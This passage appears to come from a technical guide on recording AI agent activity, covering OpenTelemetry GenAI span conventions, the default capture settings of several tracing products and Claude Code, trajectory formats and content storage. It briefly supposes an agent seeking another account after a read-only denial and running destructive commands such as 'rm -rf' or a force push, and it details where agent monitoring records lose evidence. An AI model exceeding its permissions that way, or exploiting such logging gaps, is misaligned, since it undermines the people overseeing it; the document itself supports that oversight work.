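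Searches often rely on `embeddings` calls, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can compare. These calls have their own span, which has the same two required attributes as an inference span but no attribute for the text itself.

### Tool calls

The span for a tool call is `execute_tool`, and its attribute list is short.

| Attribute | Level | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
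| `error.type` | Conditionally required | A class of error |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | The tool's name |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended | The identifier of this call |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended | What the tool is for |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended | Whether the tool is a function, an extension or a data store |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in | The arguments |
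| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in | The result, if execution succeeded |

The tool call in the Paris example might produce this span by default:

```
name                          execute_tool get_weather
start, end                    1.6 s, 4.4 s
status                        Unset
gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name              get_weather
gen_ai.tool.type              function
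gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_VSPygqKTWdrhaFErNvMV18Yl
```

With the opt-in attributes it would look like this:

```
name                          execute_tool get_weather
start, end                    1.6 s, 4.4 s
status                        Unset
gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name              get_weather
gen_ai.tool.type              function
gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_VSPygqKTWdrhaFErNvMV18Yl
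gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"location": "Paris"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result       "rainy, 57°F"
```

How much the two missing lines matter depends on the tool. A tool called `refund_order` can do only one kind of thing, so the default span is already fairly informative. A coding agent may do nearly all its work through a single shell tool, in which case the default trace mostly repeats that tool's name. The span for `cat README.md` looks just like the span for `rm -rf /srv/data`, which deletes a directory and everything in it.

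Failed calls leave less evidence than successful ones. OpenTelemetry defines the result attribute as what the tool returned "if execution was successful". When the weather service times out, the span may therefore have an error status and this attribute, and no result even with content capture on:

```
error.type                    timeout
```

Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, `error.type` should take only a small number of values, so that people can count errors by class. A message such as "permission denied: agent-7 has read-only access to payroll" might become `permission_denied`, which omits the account and the table. A span's error status can also have a short description, and some instrumentation may put the message there, but the tool conventions don't define an attribute for the message.

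This loss matters because the model usually receives the error message and chooses its next step based on it. Looking for another account after reading "read-only access" is quite different from retrying the call. A failed call may also have changed something. A payment service can charge a card and then time out before it replies, and the error class alone would not show that the customer had paid.

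The conventions also leave partly open what counts as a failure. When an agent runs a shell command that ends with an error code, the shell tool itself has worked properly. One library may therefore record a success with the error text as its result, while another may record an error with no text. Anyone setting up recording should make a tool fail on purpose and inspect the resulting span. If the error message is missing, the operator can add an attribute for it or rely on the next model call's input, where the message should appear if content capture is on.

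A tool may have run even if the trace has no `execute_tool` span for it. Instrumentation for a model provider's client library can record the model's request for a tool, but the application's own code usually runs the tool, and the instrumentation may not capture that step. OpenTelemetry therefore encourages developers to add spans for such tools by hand. When an agent reaches a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, instrumentation for the protocol may record the same execution a second time.

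### Agents and workflows

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for the larger operations around model and tool calls. The table follows a later edition, which adds `invoke_workflow`.

| Attribute | `create_agent` | `invoke_agent` | `invoke_workflow` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | Required | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required | Required | – |
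| `error.type` | Conditionally required | Conditionally required | Conditionally required |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `.name`, `.version` and `.description` | Conditionally required | Conditionally required | – |
| `gen_ai.workflow.name` | – | – | Conditionally required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Conditionally required | Conditionally required | – |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | – | Conditionally required | – |
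| Token counts and finish reasons | – | Recommended | – |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in | Opt-in | – |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | – | Opt-in | – |
| Input and output messages | – | Opt-in | Opt-in |

The `create_agent` span is mainly for remote services, where a developer defines an agent once and calls it later. An agent that runs inside its developer's program may never produce this span. The `invoke_agent` span covers a run of the agent and is the enclosing span in the drawing of the Paris example.

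`invoke_workflow` covers a process that coordinates several agents. Whether it appears depends on the framework, the library that the developer used to build the agents. CrewAI has a separate concept of a crew of agents, so its instrumentation should record a workflow. ADK treats the coordinator as another agent, so its instrumentation should record `invoke_agent`. Two similar systems could therefore produce differently labeled traces, and a search for workflows would miss the one built with ADK.

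Agent spans can also cause tokens to be counted twice. In the Paris example, the two model spans show 47 and 97 input tokens. If the agent span enclosing them holds the count for the whole run, 144, then adding up every span in the trace gives 288. Totaling only the model spans avoids this.

The earlier of the two OpenTelemetry editions recommends recording the responding model and the response identifier on the agent span. The later edition leaves both out, which is sensible because one run can involve several models and many responses. As a result, however, a search of agent spans for a particular model version may work on older records but find nothing in newer ones.

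The agent attributes describe a piece of software. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* dates the version attribute to edition 1.40 of the conventions. It argues that such fields suit a developer who wants to find the right build, but not an auditor who wants to know things like who authorized the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. That criticism seems fair. Operators can add their own attributes for approvals and permissions, but other companies' tools won't recognize the names.

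### Planning and memory

Some agents write a plan before they act, and some store notes that later runs can read. OpenTelemetry started to cover both in 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists `plan` as an agent operation and lists memory operations alongside inference and retrieval. Wang wrote the post for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic.

The planning operation goes back at least to April 2026, when *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposed it on GitHub. Krishnachaitanyakc argued that planning deserves its own span because it has its own duration, can fail on its own, and can contain other operations. The proposal added no new attributes, so a default `plan` span would show how long the agent planned but not what it planned. An investigator comparing an agent's plan with its actions would still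 need the captured text.

Memory spans could fill a more serious gap. In the example from *Towards an Agent Operating System*, an outdated memory record at step 3 caused a failure fifteen steps later. A memory span would at least show that the agent looked up a record at step 3, but to explain the failure, an investigator would also need to know which record it was and when it was last changed. Operators who adopt these spans should check that their instrumentation stores both.

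Wang adds that these spans appear only if the framework or its instrumentation emits them, and that they don't reveal a model's private reasoning. The conventions also include an event for quality scores, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which can hold a score, a label and an explanation. A separate program or model evaluates the answer, and OpenTelemetry only provides a place to store the result.

### History and present status

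OpenTelemetry formed its GenAI working group in April 2024. According to Greptime (2026), the group first covered calls to language models and later added agents, tool calls, content capture and quality evaluation.

Version 1.37, released in 2025, made the biggest breaking change for people who read records. It introduced the lists of messages shown in the inference table and the separate attribute for system instructions. Earlier versions described each message in a conversation as a separate event, so an investigator has to collect those events and put them in order to rebuild a conversation from older records. OpenTelemetry released a Python utility for version 1.37 in September 2025.

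By May 2026 the conventions had reached version 1.41, and OpenTelemetry was preparing to move the GenAI conventions to a separate repository, created on May 5 (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Wang reports that version 1.42.0 of the main conventions completed the move in June, so that the GenAI conventions could change on their own schedule. Tools may now mark the old definitions as deprecated, but only because they have moved. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on one of the old pages, directs readers to the new repository.

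OpenTelemetry's documentation gives the GenAI conventions the status "Development", and a June copy of the new repository's front page shows no published releases. Wang checked the repository on August 21 and found the same status and still no official release. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on June 22 that the working group had stabilized the conventions that month, but OpenTelemetry's pages contradict this. Shah also lists `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, but OpenTelemetry has replaced that name with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

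The mistake may come from confusion with another announcement. On May 21, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, declared that the project as a whole had graduated, the foundation's term for a project ready for widespread use. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) calls OpenTelemetry a stable standard. That is true of the long-established parts of the project, but each convention has its own status. Within a single inference span, `error.type` and the server's address and port are stable, while every `gen_ai` attribute is still in development.

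Programs can attach a schema URL to their telemetry, which is an address that identifies the edition of the conventions they follow. In the June copy of the new repository, the entry for the schema URL was "TODO". Until there is a release with such an address, operators have to record the edition some other way.

### Old and new names in the same records

Because the names keep changing, OpenTelemetry protects existing users from sudden changes. Instrumentation that follows version 1.36 or earlier should go on using its old names unless somebody sets an environment variable, a value that a program reads from its surroundings when it starts:

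```
OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN=gen_ai_latest_experimental
```

With this setting, the instrumentation emits the newest version that it supports and stops emitting the old one. (OpenTelemetry's page on agent spans gives the cutoff as 1.36.0 in one line and 1.34.0 in another, so the documentation has trouble with versions too.)

The switch keeps existing dashboards working, but a company with several agents can easily end up with mixed records. Updating a library may not change the field names. Turning on the switch changes them at the next restart, and every saved search or alert that uses the old names stops matching new data. Two programs with the switch on can still use different field names, because each emits the newest version of the conventions that its own instrumentation supports.

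Investigators can easily miss calls in records that mix old and new attribute names. Suppose a company has approved only two model providers and wants to know whether any agent called a third. A search on `gen_ai.provider.name` alone would miss an older program that called a third provider every day but still recorded the provider as `gen_ai.system`.

A simple renaming is easy to handle once somebody knows about it. OpenAI can return a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration that served a request. OpenTelemetry has renamed the attribute for this code, so a search has to try both names, as in this fragment of a database query:

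```sql
COALESCE(attributes['openai.response.system_fingerprint'],
         attributes['gen_ai.openai.response.system_fingerprint'])
```

The function `COALESCE` returns the first non-null value, but it can't convert one data structure into another. Converting between the old message events and the new message lists requires a small program. That program should write to a copy so that the original records stay unchanged in case someone later disputes what the agent's software recorded.

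Changes like these affect code as well as searches. OpenLLMetry, a set of instrumentation libraries, has its own package of field names, and its *Migration Guide* lists the breaking changes its developers made to align the package with OpenTelemetry. They removed some names from the package. Code that still uses one of those names will probably fail with an error, which makes the problem easy to notice.

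Wang advises treating the attributes a program emits as a versioned interface, pinning the version, and testing it against the backend. Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool, does part of this. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents write instrumentation for new frameworks and check the resulting telemetry with Weaver, and engineers then review the work. This kind of check can find a misspelled or outdated field name, but it can't verify whether `openai` was really the provider.

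Operators can spare a future investigator much of this work by keeping a dated list of which version of the instrumentation each program ran and whether the switch was on. Spans normally include the name and version of the library that created them, which covers part of the list. The conventions have no attribute for the switch's setting, so operators have to record it separately.

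## Checking what tracing products and agent software store by default

OpenTelemetry advises leaving the text of prompts and tool results out of a trace unless someone opts in, but companies that build on its conventions can choose their own defaults. Many tracing products record the text unless developers turn it off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, omits it by default, and recording it requires several settings. If someone guesses the default wrong, an investigator may find that the text was never recorded, or a company may store customers' messages without meaning to.

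### Products that record text by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, normally traces every run without any setup. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* lists the contents of the default trace as model calls, tool calls and their outputs, guardrails, and handoffs between agents. Developers read these traces in a dashboard on OpenAI's website, so a company that never set up tracing may still find a record of its agent there.

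The setting `trace_include_sensitive_data` controls whether traces include the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls. If it is false, the SDK still creates the spans but omits this text. A code change that OpenAI's developers merged on GitHub (2025) keeps the default at true and lets an environment variable change it. The code treats `1`, `true`, `yes` and `on` as true and any other value as false, so an operator who types `enabled` turns the text off without getting an error message. According to an unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Tracing*, tracing is unavailable to organizations with a Zero Data Retention agreement, so those customers have to make their own record.

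Sentry, a product for monitoring software errors, also traces agents. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, its agent integrations always send metadata such as model names, token counts and tool names. By default they also send prompts, system instructions, replies, tool definitions, arguments and results. Before version 3.0 of its Python library, Sentry treated this text as personal information and left it out unless the developer chose to include it. Upgrading the library can therefore start sending customers' messages to Sentry even if the developer's own code doesn't change.

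When the default scrubbers are on, Sentry's servers also remove email addresses, credit card and bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (credentials that programs send to prove who they are) from the text. This protects people, but if an agent emailed a contract to the wrong person, the trace would show the email tool and the message but not the recipient's address.

Arize's OpenInference, another set of conventions and instrumentation, has settings that hide content. Arize lists the setting for hiding inputs as off by default, and its *Mask Span Attributes* (May 2025) lists the same default for outputs. A newer Arize page explains that hiding inputs also hides tool definitions, so an operator who hides inputs should keep a separate copy of the definitions.

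Traceloop's OpenLLMetry libraries include a package for OpenAI's Agents SDK. According to its page, *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, the package writes prompts and completions to span attributes unless someone sets `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` to false. This is the opposite of OpenTelemetry's own default, despite the package's name. A developer who adds the package may also have two records of each run, one from the package and one from OpenAI's own tracing. Turning off the text in one probably leaves it in the other.

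The documentation for LangSmith and Langfuse, two platforms for storing and reading traces, implies that both record text by default. LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, lists variables that developers can set to hide inputs and outputs completely, and Langfuse offers functions that remove sensitive information before the data leaves the application.

LangSmith has settings for hiding inputs and outputs, and an anonymizer that replaces secrets in the text with a placeholder. According to LangChain, LangSmith skips the anonymizer if either setting is on. Read literally, this means that hiding only the inputs would send the outputs without anonymizing them. LangChain may have meant something narrower, but the combination is worth testing with a fake password before anyone relies on it.

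### Cloudflare's two defaults

Cloudflare hosts other companies' programs and can trace the agents among them. Developers enable tracing in a project's configuration, and what it records depends on the framework. The Think framework doesn't store messages or tool payloads by default. Flue stores messages, system instructions, and tool definitions, arguments and results.

Suppose a company has a booking agent built with Think and a refund agent built with Flue, and both appear in the same dashboard with the same kinds of spans. If a customer complains about the booking agent, the company can see that it called a tool twice and asked for one approval. If the complaint is about the refund agent, the company can also read what the customer wrote and see how much money the agent tried to send. An engineer who had only opened the refund agent's traces would have no reason to suspect that the text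 was missing from the booking agent's traces.

Cloudflare warns that even with text recording on, traces "are not a complete or lossless record of a conversation." It may truncate long messages, reasoning, arguments and results. It keeps traces for only three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan, and both periods would have ended long before Anthropic found its April incidents. Cloudflare can send traces to another system, and anyone who may need to investigate an agent should probably use that option from the start.

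### The defaults compared

The table gives the default for each product and the month of the documentation or release. "Likely" means the documentation implies the default but does not state it, and a question mark means the default is not established. "Name" means the record has a model's name, which may not identify the exact version that answered.

| Product | As of | Tracing | Prompts | Outputs | Tool arguments | Tool results | Reasoning | Approvals | Model version |
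|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Apr 2026 | On | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Sentry | Nov 2026 | Off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Name |
| OpenInference | Aug 2026 (outputs: May 2025) | Off | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | ? | ? | ? |
| OpenLLMetry, OpenAI Agents package | Apr 2026 | Off | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| LangSmith | Aug 2026 | Off | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | ? | ? | ? |
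| Langfuse | Sep 2026 | Off | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | ? | ? | ? |
| Cloudflare with Flue | Aug 2026 | Off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | Name |
| Cloudflare with Think | Aug 2026 | Off | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Name |
| Cloudflare with direct AI SDK calls | Aug 2026 | Off | No | No | No | No | No | ? | Name |
| Claude Code | Oct 2026 | Off | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Name |
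| Cowork | Nov 2026 | Off | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | ? |
| Claude Platform export | Oct 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

"Off" includes products that record nothing until a developer installs them. The content columns show what a product records once someone has turned it on.

Most of the question marks are in the last three columns. Makers tend to document prompts and outputs carefully because of privacy law. Reasoning, approvals and the exact model matter more to an investigator, but the documentation is often unclear about whether a product records them.

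An operator can settle most of these cases in an afternoon by putting a different nonsense word in the prompt, in a tool argument and in a file that the agent reads, running the agent once, and searching the backend for all three words. Saving a dated copy of the documentation also helps, because most of these makers do not date their pages.

### Claude Code's metrics, events and traces

Claude Code can export metrics, events and traces, each with its own switch. All are off until someone sets `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and chooses where to send the data.

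The metrics are running totals of things like sessions, tokens, estimated cost, lines of code and commits. They can show that a session cost far more than usual, or that somebody rejected an unusual number of edits.

Events are more useful to an investigator. Claude Code writes one when a user submits a prompt, when the model replies, when a tool finishes and when someone allows or refuses a tool call. It also writes one when it compacts a conversation that has become too long. That event includes the conversation's approximate size before and after, but not the summary that replaced the older messages. All events that follow from one prompt have the same `prompt.id`.

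Traces are still in beta and need a second switch. Anthropic's *Monitoring* has this drawing of the spans, shortened here:

```
claude_code.interaction
├── claude_code.llm_request
└── claude_code.tool
    ├── claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user
    ├── claude_code.tool.execution
    └── (Agent tool) the subagent's own spans
```

Each prompt normally starts a new trace, so a session with ten prompts produces ten traces. A reader can join them by session identifier. The `blocked_on_user` span covers the wait for permission. When the main agent starts a subagent to do part of the task, the subagent's spans appear under the tool call that started it.

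Some of the field names come from OpenTelemetry, but not always from its latest version. As of September 2026, Claude Code recorded the provider under `gen_ai.system`, a name OpenTelemetry has replaced. Failed tool calls are also easy to miss, because Claude Code marks the failure on the `tool.execution` span. The `tool` span above it always ends with the status `UNSET`, so a search for failed `claude_code.tool` spans finds nothing.

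By default, Anthropic describes this telemetry as "structural": it covers durations, model names and tool names but not what the agent read or wrote. Suppose the agent runs `git push --force origin main`, which can overwrite other people's work in a shared code repository. The default span would include these attributes:

```
tool_name             Bash
bash_command_class    vcs
bash_argv0            git
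```

This shows more than OpenTelemetry's default tool span would, because a reader can see that the agent used `git`, a version control program. But the harmless `git status`, which only lists changed files, would produce the same three lines.

### The settings that add text

Several settings add the missing text:

| Setting | What it adds | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The user's prompts, on events and spans | Also adds the model's replies to events, unless the next setting is `0` |
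| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The model's replies, on events | Omits the model's thinking and its tool requests |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths, other arguments and full error messages | Shortens long arguments, but keeps shell commands whole |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Tool output, on spans | Needs tracing; 60 KB per attribute; many results missing |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=1` | The request and response of each model call, on events | 60 KB per body; omits the model's thinking |
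| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=file:<dir>` | The same, as complete files | Omits the model's thinking; the operator has to collect the files |

In the `git` example, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` would add the complete command, and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` would add what it printed if it succeeded.

Raw request bodies come closest to a full transcript, because each one contains the system prompt, the conversation so far and the tool results. But 60 KB of English text is only about 15,000 tokens, and a long session can easily exceed that. If Claude Code keeps the beginning of a request and cuts the end, the newest messages are probably lost. The file option avoids this and also writes an index that links each response to its request and to the matching entry in the local transcript. The files are first written to the agent's machine, so an operator should copy them elsewhere promptly.

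Administrators can apply these settings across a company through managed settings, which override a developer's own. A code repository's settings can't turn telemetry on, but Anthropic notes that they can turn off an exporter unless managed settings or a few other sources have already set it. Anyone who depends on the record should therefore set the exporters in managed settings, because otherwise opening a repository that turns them off could stop the logging.

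### What Claude Code's spans still omit

Even with the ordinary settings for prompts, tool details and tool content turned on, the trace spans leave out the system prompt and the model's replies, which go only to events. A mode called detailed beta tracing can add both, but in interactive sessions it works only for organizations that Anthropic has approved. The other way to get the system prompt is from raw bodies.

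No ordinary setting adds the model's thinking to Claude Code's exported telemetry. Claude Code leaves it out of reply events and always removes it from raw bodies. When Anthropic reviewed its evaluation runs, it relied on that kind of text to explain why its models acted as they did. An operator with only the exported telemetry would lack this evidence unless the model happened to explain itself in an ordinary reply.

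`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` also misses many results. Claude Code records a tool's output only after a successful return, so a failed call leaves nothing there, although `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` can save the error message. Among successful calls, the spans still omit:

- the output of any tool other than Read, Edit, Write, Bash, the two web tools and Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, which means that whatever a subagent reports through the Agent tool is missing
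- images, PDFs and repeated reads of an unchanged file
- edits and writes, unless `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is also on
- web results that arrive after Claude Code has moved the call to the background

These rules change quickly. In July 2026, the monitoring vendor Fiddler listed model responses, tool inputs, and tool outputs as unavailable in Claude Code's spans. Anthropic's September page described tool output on spans but did not mention these exceptions. The October page lists them, along with a minimum version of 2.1.283 for web and MCP results. An investigator who finds no web results in a trace should check the Claude Code version before concluding that the agent never used the web.

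Claude Code records approvals relatively well. For each permission decision, it stores whether the answer was yes or no and where it came from. A source of `user_temporary` generally means that a person approved the call at a prompt, and `hook` means that a script decided. The least informative source is `config`, because it covers several cases and the event doesn't identify which one applied. The cases are company policy, personal rules, command-line flags, the current permission mode, tools that are always safe, and calls allowed by an earlier approval in the same session. If a person approves all file edits and a later edit goes wrong, the record for that edit might show only `config`.

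Token counts need conversion before anyone compares them with another agent's. Claude Code's `input_tokens` excludes tokens that the provider read from or wrote to its cache, while OpenTelemetry's input count includes them. Suppose a call has 2,000 uncached tokens, 90,000 read from the cache and 3,000 written to it:

$$2{,}000 + 90{,}000 + 3{,}000 = 95{,}000$$

A program that copied the first number into OpenTelemetry's field would report about 2% of the real input.

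### Cowork and the Claude Platform

Cowork, which runs tasks in Anthropic's desktop app, has separate telemetry from Claude Code. A collector set up for Cowork receives nothing from Claude Code's terminal version or the app's Code tab, so a company can easily believe it is recording all its Claude agents when it is missing some.

Cowork normally exports events but no traces. Traces are available in beta for companies that run it through another model provider. A setting on each user's device, `otlpContentCapture`, determines whether the events contain prompts, replies and tool arguments. If it is unset, current versions send only metadata, but according to Anthropic, some older versions sent the text, so two laptops with the same configuration could produce different records. Setting it to `[]`, an empty list, makes every version that supports the setting send only metadata. An empty string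 doesn't work, because the app treats it as unset.

"Metadata only" still includes the paths of folders that a user connects to a task, and a path such as `/clients/smith-divorce` can reveal a client's name and legal matter. For accounts with Anthropic, the metadata also includes the user's email address.

In a mode where a classifier can approve tool calls automatically, Cowork's approval event can include the classifier's verdict. The verdict shows whether the classifier blocked a call or Cowork refused it because the check couldn't finish. Enterprise customers can also request session transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, which may help if the events have no text.

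Defaults differ between Anthropic's products, so one product's default doesn't reliably predict another's. For Anthropic's agents for office software, *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* describes a span tree for every turn, including the user's prompt, model calls and tool executions.

In October 2026, Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers, so that they can send traces to the monitoring tools they already use. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the public beta covers the Messages API, its software libraries, and Claude Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's developer console already had a timeline of content, tool calls and results for Managed Agents.

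The export is likely to be less complete for the Messages API than for Managed Agents. A developer who calls the Messages API usually runs the tools in their own harness, so Anthropic's servers can't record how long a database query took or which account it used. To capture those details, the developer still has to trace the harness.

Other companies' tools can also miss part of a Managed Agents run. LangChain says LangSmith traces only top-level session events and doesn't yet fully trace subagents. If the main agent assigns a subagent to delete old files, the trace may show the assignment but not the deletions.

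### Formats that keep the whole trajectory

Some formats are organized around the trajectory and treat timing as extra information. They come mostly from people who test agents or train models on agent behavior, and who need the text.

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing models. For each evaluation, it writes a log that includes the task, the model, the settings, the code revision and the versions of installed packages. For each attempt at a task, the log contains the input, the expected answer, the messages, the score and a detailed list of events, including model calls, tool calls, approvals and operations in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works.

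An ordinary span tree has no standard place for the expected answer or the state of the task. Inspect's log records both, so a reader can check whether a low score came from the agent, the task or the scorer. But Inspect records only what happens inside the evaluation. If an agent reaches a real company's server, the log has the agent's side of the connection and nothing from the server.

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) comes from Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks. An ATIF file is a single JSON document (structured text that most programming languages can read). It identifies the agent and model, then lists numbered steps. A step can include a message, the model's reasoning, tool calls with their arguments, the results and token counts. The format can also store the exact tokens and their probabilities, which people use for training. A person can read the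 file from top to bottom as a conversation, which is hard to do with spans.

Coding agents also write session files to the user's disk, often without any setup. Codex keeps such files, and Claude Code stores each session under `~/.claude/projects`, with a separate entry for each piece of a model's reply and a link from one entry to the next. If nobody had turned on content capture before an incident, these files may be the only text left.

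By default, Claude Code deletes session files older than 30 days, but only when someone uses the program. A laptop unused for two months may still have old sessions that disappear shortly after its owner opens Claude Code to look into a problem, so an investigator should copy the session folder before opening the program. Anthropic also treats the file format as internal and changes it between versions, so a script that reads current files may fail on those from later versions.

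The research framework *AgentTrace* keeps three categories of record. Operational records cover function calls and their timing, cognitive records cover prompts, replies and stated reasoning, and contextual records cover interactions with databases and web services. A span tree can contain all of this, but often as loose attributes that each developer names differently. Separate categories make missing data easy to notice. For example, sorting Claude Code's default telemetry this way would leave only lengths and token counts in the cognitive category.

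### What conversion loses

Companies often convert records so that they can view all their agents in one place. A converter can't restore information that the original record never had. For example, OpenTelemetry's default spans leave out message content, so converting them to ATIF produces a valid file whose messages are empty.

Timing is the main loss in the direction of a transcript. Suppose a model requests two tools in one reply, `run_tests` and `deploy`, and the harness runs them together:

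```
span                     time
execute_tool run_tests   0.0–9.0 s   [==================]
execute_tool deploy      0.0–3.0 s   [======]
```

In ATIF the same moment becomes one step:

```
step 7    source       agent
          tool calls   run_tests, deploy
          results      "2 tests failed", "deployed"
```

The spans show that the new code went live six seconds before the tests finished. From the ATIF step alone, a reader could conclude that the agent read the failed tests and deployed anyway, unless they remember that a model can't see a tool's result until the next time the model is called. ATIF records a time for the step but has no standard start and end times for each tool call, so a program that converts the file back into spans has to invent those times.

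Converting an evaluation log into a trace usually loses text and structure. A trace backend may limit an attribute to 64 KB, which is too small for a long conversation. The score in an Inspect log can be stored in OpenTelemetry's evaluation event, but the expected answer and many of the sandbox operations have no matching attribute. The converter has to drop them or put them in custom fields that other tools will ignore.

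ATIF has no standard field for approvals. If a converter drops Claude Code's permission events, a call that a person approved looks the same as one that the harness allowed automatically. The best protection is to keep the original file with the converted one and record the converter's version.

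## Capturing prompts, outputs and tool results

An operator who wants to keep the text of a run has to decide where to store it, how to avoid saving the same messages hundreds of times, and what to remove.

### Three patterns

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle instructions, inputs and outputs:

1. Record none of them, which is the default.
2. Record them on the model spans. This suits test environments and other cases where the volume is manageable and the trace storage meets any privacy rules that apply.
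3. Store them elsewhere, under separate access rules, and put a reference on the span. This is the pattern that OpenTelemetry recommends for production.

Some instrumentation can also write the text to events. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), its Python package for GenAI instrumentation has four capture modes:

| Mode | Where the text goes |
|---|---|
| `NO_CONTENT` | Nowhere (the default) |
| `SPAN_ONLY` | Span attributes |
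| `EVENT_ONLY` | A separate event for each model call |
| `SPAN_AND_EVENT` | Both |

Events can hold a list of messages as structured data, while a span may have to hold the whole list as one long string. But `EVENT_ONLY` works only if the program also has logging set up. A separate variable, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_EMIT_EVENT`, can turn the events off and takes precedence, so an operator who sets it to `false` and chooses `EVENT_ONLY` will probably capture no messages. The package also leaves out the list of retrieved documents in this mode, because it writes that list only to spans.

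### The upload hook

OpenTelemetry's design for separate storage relies on a hook, operator-supplied code that the instrumentation calls at a fixed point. The instrumentation passes the hook the instructions, the input and output messages, and the span. The hook can upload the text, put a reference to it on the span, or change the text before anything else stores it. The hook should work even when the settings for recording text on spans are off, so an operator can keep the text out of the trace backend.

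Instrumentation that supports the hook should call it regardless of the sampling decision, even for runs whose spans the system discards to save space. If the only reference to the text is on a discarded span, the text still exists but nobody can find it. The hook should therefore also write the trace, span and conversation identifiers into the stored file.

The Python package includes a ready-made hook, which needs two settings:

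```
OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_COMPLETION_HOOK=upload
OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_UPLOAD_BASE_PATH=gs://my_bucket
```

A recording problem should not crash the agent, so the package lets the agent continue when an upload fails. As a result, text can go missing without anyone noticing. According to OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the package drops new uploads when its queue is full, and the queue holds 20 by default. A program that runs dozens of agents could fill it quickly if the storage is slow. If the hook fails, the package logs a warning and continues. If an operator misspells the hook's name, the OpenTelemetry source code substitutes a hook that does nothing, without logging a message.

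OpenTelemetry's developers have fixed some of these problems. Since version 0.3b0, the package has logged an error when the library it needs for uploads fails to load, and since version 0.4b0 it has tested the upload when the program starts. The developers also changed the instrumentation for Google's models to call the hook even when the model call fails. Text captured by older versions of that instrumentation may therefore lack the failed calls, which are often the ones an investigator wants. Comparing the number of stored inputs with the number of model calls in the metrics each day would reveal most losses.

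### References without a common format

OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions had only a "TODO" in place of instructions for recording a reference. By June, OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation* documented two attributes for the addresses of uploaded files, `gen_ai.input.messages.ref` and `gen_ai.output.messages.ref`. The October description of the shared Python package doesn't mention either name.

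Tools differ in how they record references to stored content. Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* describes references in the labels of log entries, while a Google plugin for agent records keeps large items in cloud storage and a structured `ObjectRef` in a database. The GenAI conventions still had no official release when Wang checked in August, so any common format was at most a draft then, and operators should record which format they use.

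If a trace stores the address of a file and someone later overwrites that file, the address still works but leads to different text. Storing a hash of the original text next to the address makes the change detectable. Hashes can also reduce storage costs by identifying duplicate text, which then needs to be stored only once.

### Saving each message once

Saving every input in full means saving the early messages again and again. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The saved inputs then contain

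$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 2{,}000 \times 20{,}100 = 40{,}200{,}000$$

tokens, or about 160 MB at four bytes a token. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would store 160 GB a day. Moving the text to separate storage may make each gigabyte cheaper, but there are just as many of them.

The conversation itself has only 200 × 2,000 = 400,000 tokens, or 1.6 MB. An operator can save each message once and refer to it by its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good method such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to find two different texts that share one. Each model call then needs only an ordered list of hashes:

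```
call 1   a1f3 7c20
call 2   a1f3 7c20 9e4b 55d0
call 3   a1f3 7c20 9e4b 55d0 31aa c6e8
```

(These are shortened. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in its usual written form.)

To rebuild the input of call 2, an investigator fetches the four messages and puts them in the listed order. Recomputing their hashes shows whether anyone has changed a message since the harness made the list.

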